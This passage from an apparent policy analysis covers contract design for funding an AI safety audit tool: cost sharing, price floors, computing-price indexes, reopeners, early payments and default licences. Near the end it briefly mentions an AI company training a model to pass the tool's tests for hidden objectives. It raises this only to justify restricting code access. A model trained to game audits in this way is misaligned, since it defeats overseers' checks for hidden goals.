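If the parties know too little to set a firm target, FAR allows them to start with a provisional one and negotiate a firm one at an agreed point during the work. For the audit tool, they could negotiate the firm target once the prototype works. The initial contract limits how far the target profit can move, which gives the developer some protection against hold-up.

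### The case for and against sharing

A fixed price gives the developer the strongest reason to save money, but it works badly when the plan has to change. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model this trade-off using facts from private construction. In their model, the buyer pays for a detailed design before signing, and renegotiation is costly. They find that reimbursing costs is better than a fixed price for more complex projects. In a 1999 version of the paper, they find the same for projects where early completion is more valuable. An AI safety tool probably fits both descriptions, because new models can change what it has to do and a late tool may miss the models it was meant to check.

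Renegotiation can be expensive even in a familiar industry. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimate that adapting highway paving contracts costs 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid. On the $80 million audit contract, that would be about $6 million to $11 million. The actual cost could be higher, because a road is much easier to specify than a test for hidden objectives.

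A buyer can also pay too much for a fixed price even when nobody renegotiates. Makovšek and Bridge find that contractors charge a disproportionate premium for firmly promising to finish large projects on time and on budget, and attribute the premium to uncertainty at the time of bidding. Officials may overlook it because overruns are embarrassing and easy to measure, while it is hard to show that a project was expensive from the start. Most of the evidence comes from roads, and Makovšek and Bridge stress that there is little of it.

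Some developers may refuse a fixed price. Besser (2025), in *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, reports that Boeing lost billions of dollars on fixed-price programmes, including a tanker aircraft and the replacement for Air Force One. Its chief financial officer then said the company did not intend to sign new fixed-price development contracts. A safety start-up has even more reason to refuse, because it could not survive losses on that scale.

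Sharing costs weakens the developer's incentive to control them. Suppose the developer could save $1 million by moving its best engineer from a commercial product to the audit tool, but would lose $700,000 in sales. Under a fixed price, it would gain $300,000 by moving her. If the buyer and developer split costs equally, the developer would keep only $500,000 of the saving, less than the lost sales, so it would not move her. A fee set as a percentage of cost is worse still because it makes waste profitable, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) bans it.

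Cost sharing also requires the buyer to inspect the developer's accounts. FAR permits the incentive contract only if the contractor's accounting system is adequate and there is enough cost information to set reasonable targets. A developer that sells other products could charge $2 million of those products' computing costs to the audit tool and collect $1 million from the buyer. Similarly, if an AI company's donated computing credits are valued at list price in the target cost but at zero in the final cost, the developer keeps half of the difference without having reduced any costs itself.

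The developer still gains by exaggerating its costs before signing, though less than under a fixed price. Raising the target by $10 million raises the price by $5 million, whatever the tool costs. The buyer can reduce this problem by offering a choice of contracts. Suppose only the developer knows in advance whether development will cost $20 million or $40 million. The buyer lets the developer choose between a fixed price of $30 million and a payment of $20 million plus half of the actual cost.

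| Developer's profit | Development costs $20 million | Development costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $30 million | $10 million | −$10 million |
| $20 million plus half of the cost | $10 million | $0 |

If the fixed payment were slightly higher, the low-cost developer would choose it and the high-cost developer would choose cost sharing. If the two costs are equally likely, the buyer pays about $35 million on average. A single fixed price would have to be $40 million to attract both. Besser recommends a related scheme for weapons programmes, in which the government reimburses costs but designs the fee so that contractors do best by giving honest estimates.

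Bajari and Tadelis also suggest why buyers so often choose a plain fixed price or plain reimbursement over other incentive contracts. A buyer with few accountants may do better to reimburse the costs of an uncertain early stage up to a limit, then fix the price of the rest. US policy now favours fixed prices but still allows this approach. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) describes rules from July 2026 that make fixed-price contracts the default and require senior approval for many large contracts of other kinds. Research and development contracts are exempt from this approval.

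### Price floors

Cost sharing usually involves a settlement after the work is done. A price floor is simpler because it sets the minimum in advance and the buyer does not need to see the seller's accounts.

Under the falling-price contract, the price drops to $110,000 per audit in the fourth year, when 100 audits are due, so a developer whose audits cost $150,000 each may stop after the third year. A price floor of $150,000 raises the fourth-year price by $40,000 per audit. This costs the buyer an extra $4 million if all 100 audits would have taken place anyway, but it keeps those audits if the developer would otherwise have stopped.

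The buyer doesn't know in advance which case it will face. Without the floor, it pays $37.25 million on average and receives 175 audits, counting failed prototypes. With the floor, it pays $42 million and receives 200. The extra 25 audits therefore cost $190,000 each, which is just worth it for a buyer that values an audit at $200,000. The buyer could also lower the earlier prices to pay for the floor.

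A price floor also reduces the penalty for finishing late. If the price depends on the date and keeps falling by $60,000 a year, a developer that finishes a year late loses $24 million in revenue over 400 audits. The $150,000 floor cuts that loss to $14 million, so the developer would lose less by putting the audit tool aside for a more profitable project. To prevent this, the buyer can apply the floor to the last 100 audits instead of to a calendar year, and penalise lateness separately. The floor should also override any automatic price cut like the one in Frontier's template. Otherwise, a cheap sale to another customer could bring the price below the floor.

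### Indexing to computing prices

A floor protects the developer from bad management as much as from bad luck. An index is more selective because it changes the price only when a published measure of costs changes. FAR lets agencies adjust a fixed price according to published prices, a cost index, or what the contractor actually pays for labour and materials. Under its guidance, adjustments for labour and materials should be limited to events beyond the contractor's control. The standard clause for actual costs is for work without major design or development, so it would suit the audits better than building the tool.

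Suppose the expected $100,000 cost of an audit consists of $60,000 for staff and $40,000 for computing. The contract could set the price per audit at:

$60,000 + $40,000 × (computing index now ÷ computing index at signing)

The price of an audit falls to $80,000 if computing prices halve and rises to $140,000 if they double. A limit on increases would protect the buyer's budget but leave the developer exposed to a large rise in computing prices. Several of the FAR's standard clauses cap total increases at 10 per cent, although a senior contracting official can approve more. Under that cap, the price of this audit could rise only to $110,000.

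An index can also move the price in the wrong direction. Suppose the price of a token halves but the next model needs three times as many tokens per audit. The computing for an audit then costs $60,000 and the whole audit costs $120,000, but the index lowers the audit's price to $80,000. The developer loses $40,000 per audit because the index tracks the price of tokens but not the number used.

The parties could instead tie the price to an index of what it costs to run a standard set of tests on whichever model the developer is auditing. An independent organisation would run the tests and publish the cost. The index would reflect longer reasoning as well as token prices. However, the AI company under audit might control the index, because it sets the list price of its own model. If it doubled that price and privately gave the developer a discount, the buyer would pay an extra $40,000 per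 audit for a cost the developer never incurred. The buyer could prevent this by checking the developer's computing invoices.

The buyer should also avoid paying for the same risk twice. A developer that has already added a margin for higher computing prices should remove it before the contract adds an index. FAR requires officials to check for this duplication when they set the base price.

### Reopening the price

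If no index follows costs closely enough, the parties can agree to renegotiate the price later. FAR describes a contract with a firm price for an initial period and new prices for later periods, negotiated at times stated in advance. The initial period should be as long as the parties can reasonably price, and each later period should last at least a year. The contract can include a price ceiling. For the audit tool, the parties could fix the price of the first year's 100 audits and use the developer's records from that year to price the rest.

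The developer then has a reason to run up costs in the first year. If it spends an unnecessary $30,000 on each of the first 100 audits, it loses $3 million. But if this persuades the buyer to add $30,000 to the price of each of the other 300, the developer gains $9 million on those audits by returning to its normal costs.

The buyer can abuse the clause too. Under the falling-price contract, the first 100 audits bring in $29 million and cost an average of $10 million to run, leaving $19 million towards an average development cost of $30 million. If the buyer then insisted on paying only the running cost, which would be another case of hold-up, the developer would remain $11 million short.

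A narrower clause would let the parties renegotiate only the part of the price that covers running costs. In the falling schedule, this part is $100,000 a year. The rest, which falls from $190,000 in the first year to $10,000 in the fourth, pays for development and the risk of failure, so it should stay fixed. The contract could state which events would allow renegotiation, such as a new model that doubles the computing needed for a standard audit. If the parties can't agree within a month, an independent expert could choose the price within limits set at signing.

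### Early money followed by a purchase

Price floors, indexes and reopening clauses all apply after the tool exists. A developer that can't afford the design work needs money sooner, and a buyer can provide it while still paying the rest of the contract price on delivery.

Frontier makes two kinds of purchase, prepurchases and offtakes. Its *Request for prepurchase proposals* (2024) offered young companies $500,000 before they delivered anything. Applicants needed laboratory results, and Frontier accepted a higher risk of failure than in its offtake agreements, which were worth about $10 million to $50 million. It expected companies seeking an offtake to be ready to commit to a price for several years. Its *Request for offtake proposals* (2023) asked for more evidence for larger offtakes, including quotes for major equipment and preferably a system that had already removed at least a ton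 of carbon dioxide a day in the field.

In January 2025, Frontier (2025) told its buyers that about three-quarters of its offtake companies had started with a prepurchase. It had signed 11 offtakes and 33 prepurchases by then, so roughly eight of the 33 had moved on to a larger contract. At $500,000 each, 33 prepurchases would cost $16.5 million, compared with the $279 million of offtakes Frontier signed in 2024 alone.

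The three-quarters figure doesn't show that the early money caused the later success, because Frontier chose both groups and may have recognised good companies early. But a small purchase let Frontier watch a company work before committing much more. A buyer of safety tools could use paid pilots in the same way.

One supplier in the vaccine programme, the Serum Institute of India, received early grants as well as a supply contract. Grants can bring in a developer that could not finance years of research on the promise of later sales. But they also make it hard to tell how much the commitment contributed to the Serum Institute's entry or its $2 price.

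Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, used contracts that Kremer and colleagues describe as varying widely in form. The government owed Pfizer its $2 billion only if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorised it for emergency use, so Pfizer carried the risk of failure. Canada took on more of the risk when it paid another vaccine maker, Medicago, $150 million in advance. According to a statement on openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings, the money was for manufacturing work that Medicago had to do before it knew whether it would get authorisation. Payment on approval suits a company with Pfizer's resources, but many developers of AI safety tools would need some money earlier.

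A contract for the audit tool can combine the two. Suppose the buyer pays $5 million for the design, then $250,000 for each of the first 100 audits and $150,000 for each of the other 300. The buyer pays a total of $75 million if the tool works and $5 million if the prototype fails, so the average payment is still $40 million. The table compares this contract with the top-up and milestone contracts when the developer can stop without paying damages.

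| | Top-up | Milestones | Design payment and top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss if the prototype fails | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Own money needed before acceptance, high finishing cost | $40 million | $30 million | $35 million |
| Audits delivered at a unit cost of $150,000 | 400 | Almost none | 400 |
| Buyer's average payment | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million |
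| Average payment per delivered audit | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

If it fails, the developer loses half as much as it would under the top-up contract. It has no reason to stop, because even the lowest price covers the highest unit cost. It needs more money before acceptance than it would under the milestone contract, because the buyer pays nothing for the prototype or the finished tool.

The design payment brings back one weakness of the milestone contract. Once the developer had collected the payment, it would stop work after any bad news about the prototype. The buyer could instead pay $3 million for the design and $290,000 for each of the first 100 audits. The buyer's average payment would stay at $40 million, and the developer would expect to gain $2 million by continuing, but it would lose $7 million if the prototype failed.

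This contract doesn't protect the developer from weak demand. If users want only 200 audits, the developer loses an average of $5 million on a tool that works. A guaranteed quantity would remove that loss.

### If the developer stops

A developer can go bankrupt, or abandon the tool for a better business, even if the next audit would be profitable. The usual remedy is for the developer to pay the buyer. *Pairing provision price and default remedy*, a theoretical study of research contracts, finds that the buyer does best by offering a choice of contracts in which a higher price comes with a larger payment on default. Developers that are better at research choose the higher price. This helps the buyer select a developer, but a bankrupt developer may not be able to pay.

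The buyer can instead secure a licence that would let it, or a team it hires, keep running and updating the software if the developer misses an agreed number of audits. The licence also weakens any threat by the developer to stop running audits. Suppose an audit costs $150,000 to run and the buyer values it at $200,000. Without a licence, the developer could demand up to $200,000 per audit to continue. If another team could take over for a one-off cost of $3 million and also run audits for $150,000 each, the buyer would never need to pay more than an average of $157,500 per audit over 400 audits.

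The buyer might misuse the licence by withholding payments until the developer fails, and then taking the tool. An independent expert should therefore confirm that the developer has defaulted. The licence should also restrict who can see the code, because an AI company that knew exactly how the tool worked could train a model to pass its tests.

A licence is of little use if the buyer can't get the software, so the developer should deposit each new version with a third party. For another team to run an audit tool, the deposit must include the source code, the weights of any model the tool uses, the test models with planted objectives, and setup instructions. The third party can check the deposit by rebuilding the tool once a year and repeating an old audit. The new team also needs access to the AI companies' models, so the access agreements should be transferable.

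Adding a second supplier costs more but protects the buyer if the first one fails. The vaccine programme paid a higher tail price partly to avoid depending on one manufacturer. In the audit example, paying a second developer to build a prototype would cost $10 million. If the two projects succeed or fail independently, this raises the chance of at least one working prototype from 50 to 75 per cent. Finishing a tool and running 400 audits costs another $60 million on average. The second prototype is therefore worth funding only if the buyer values an audit at more than $250,000, leaving aside its value as a backup if the first developer later stops.

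The buyer could wait and fund the second prototype only if the first one failed. This would halve the average extra cost, but the tool would arrive later and there would be no backup if the first developer succeeded and then stopped. A cheaper backup is to license the first developer's tool to a second team and give that team a small share of the audits each year. If the buyer paid the second team $250,000 for each of ten audits a year, instead of the tail price of $150,000, keeping that team ready would cost an extra $1 million a year.
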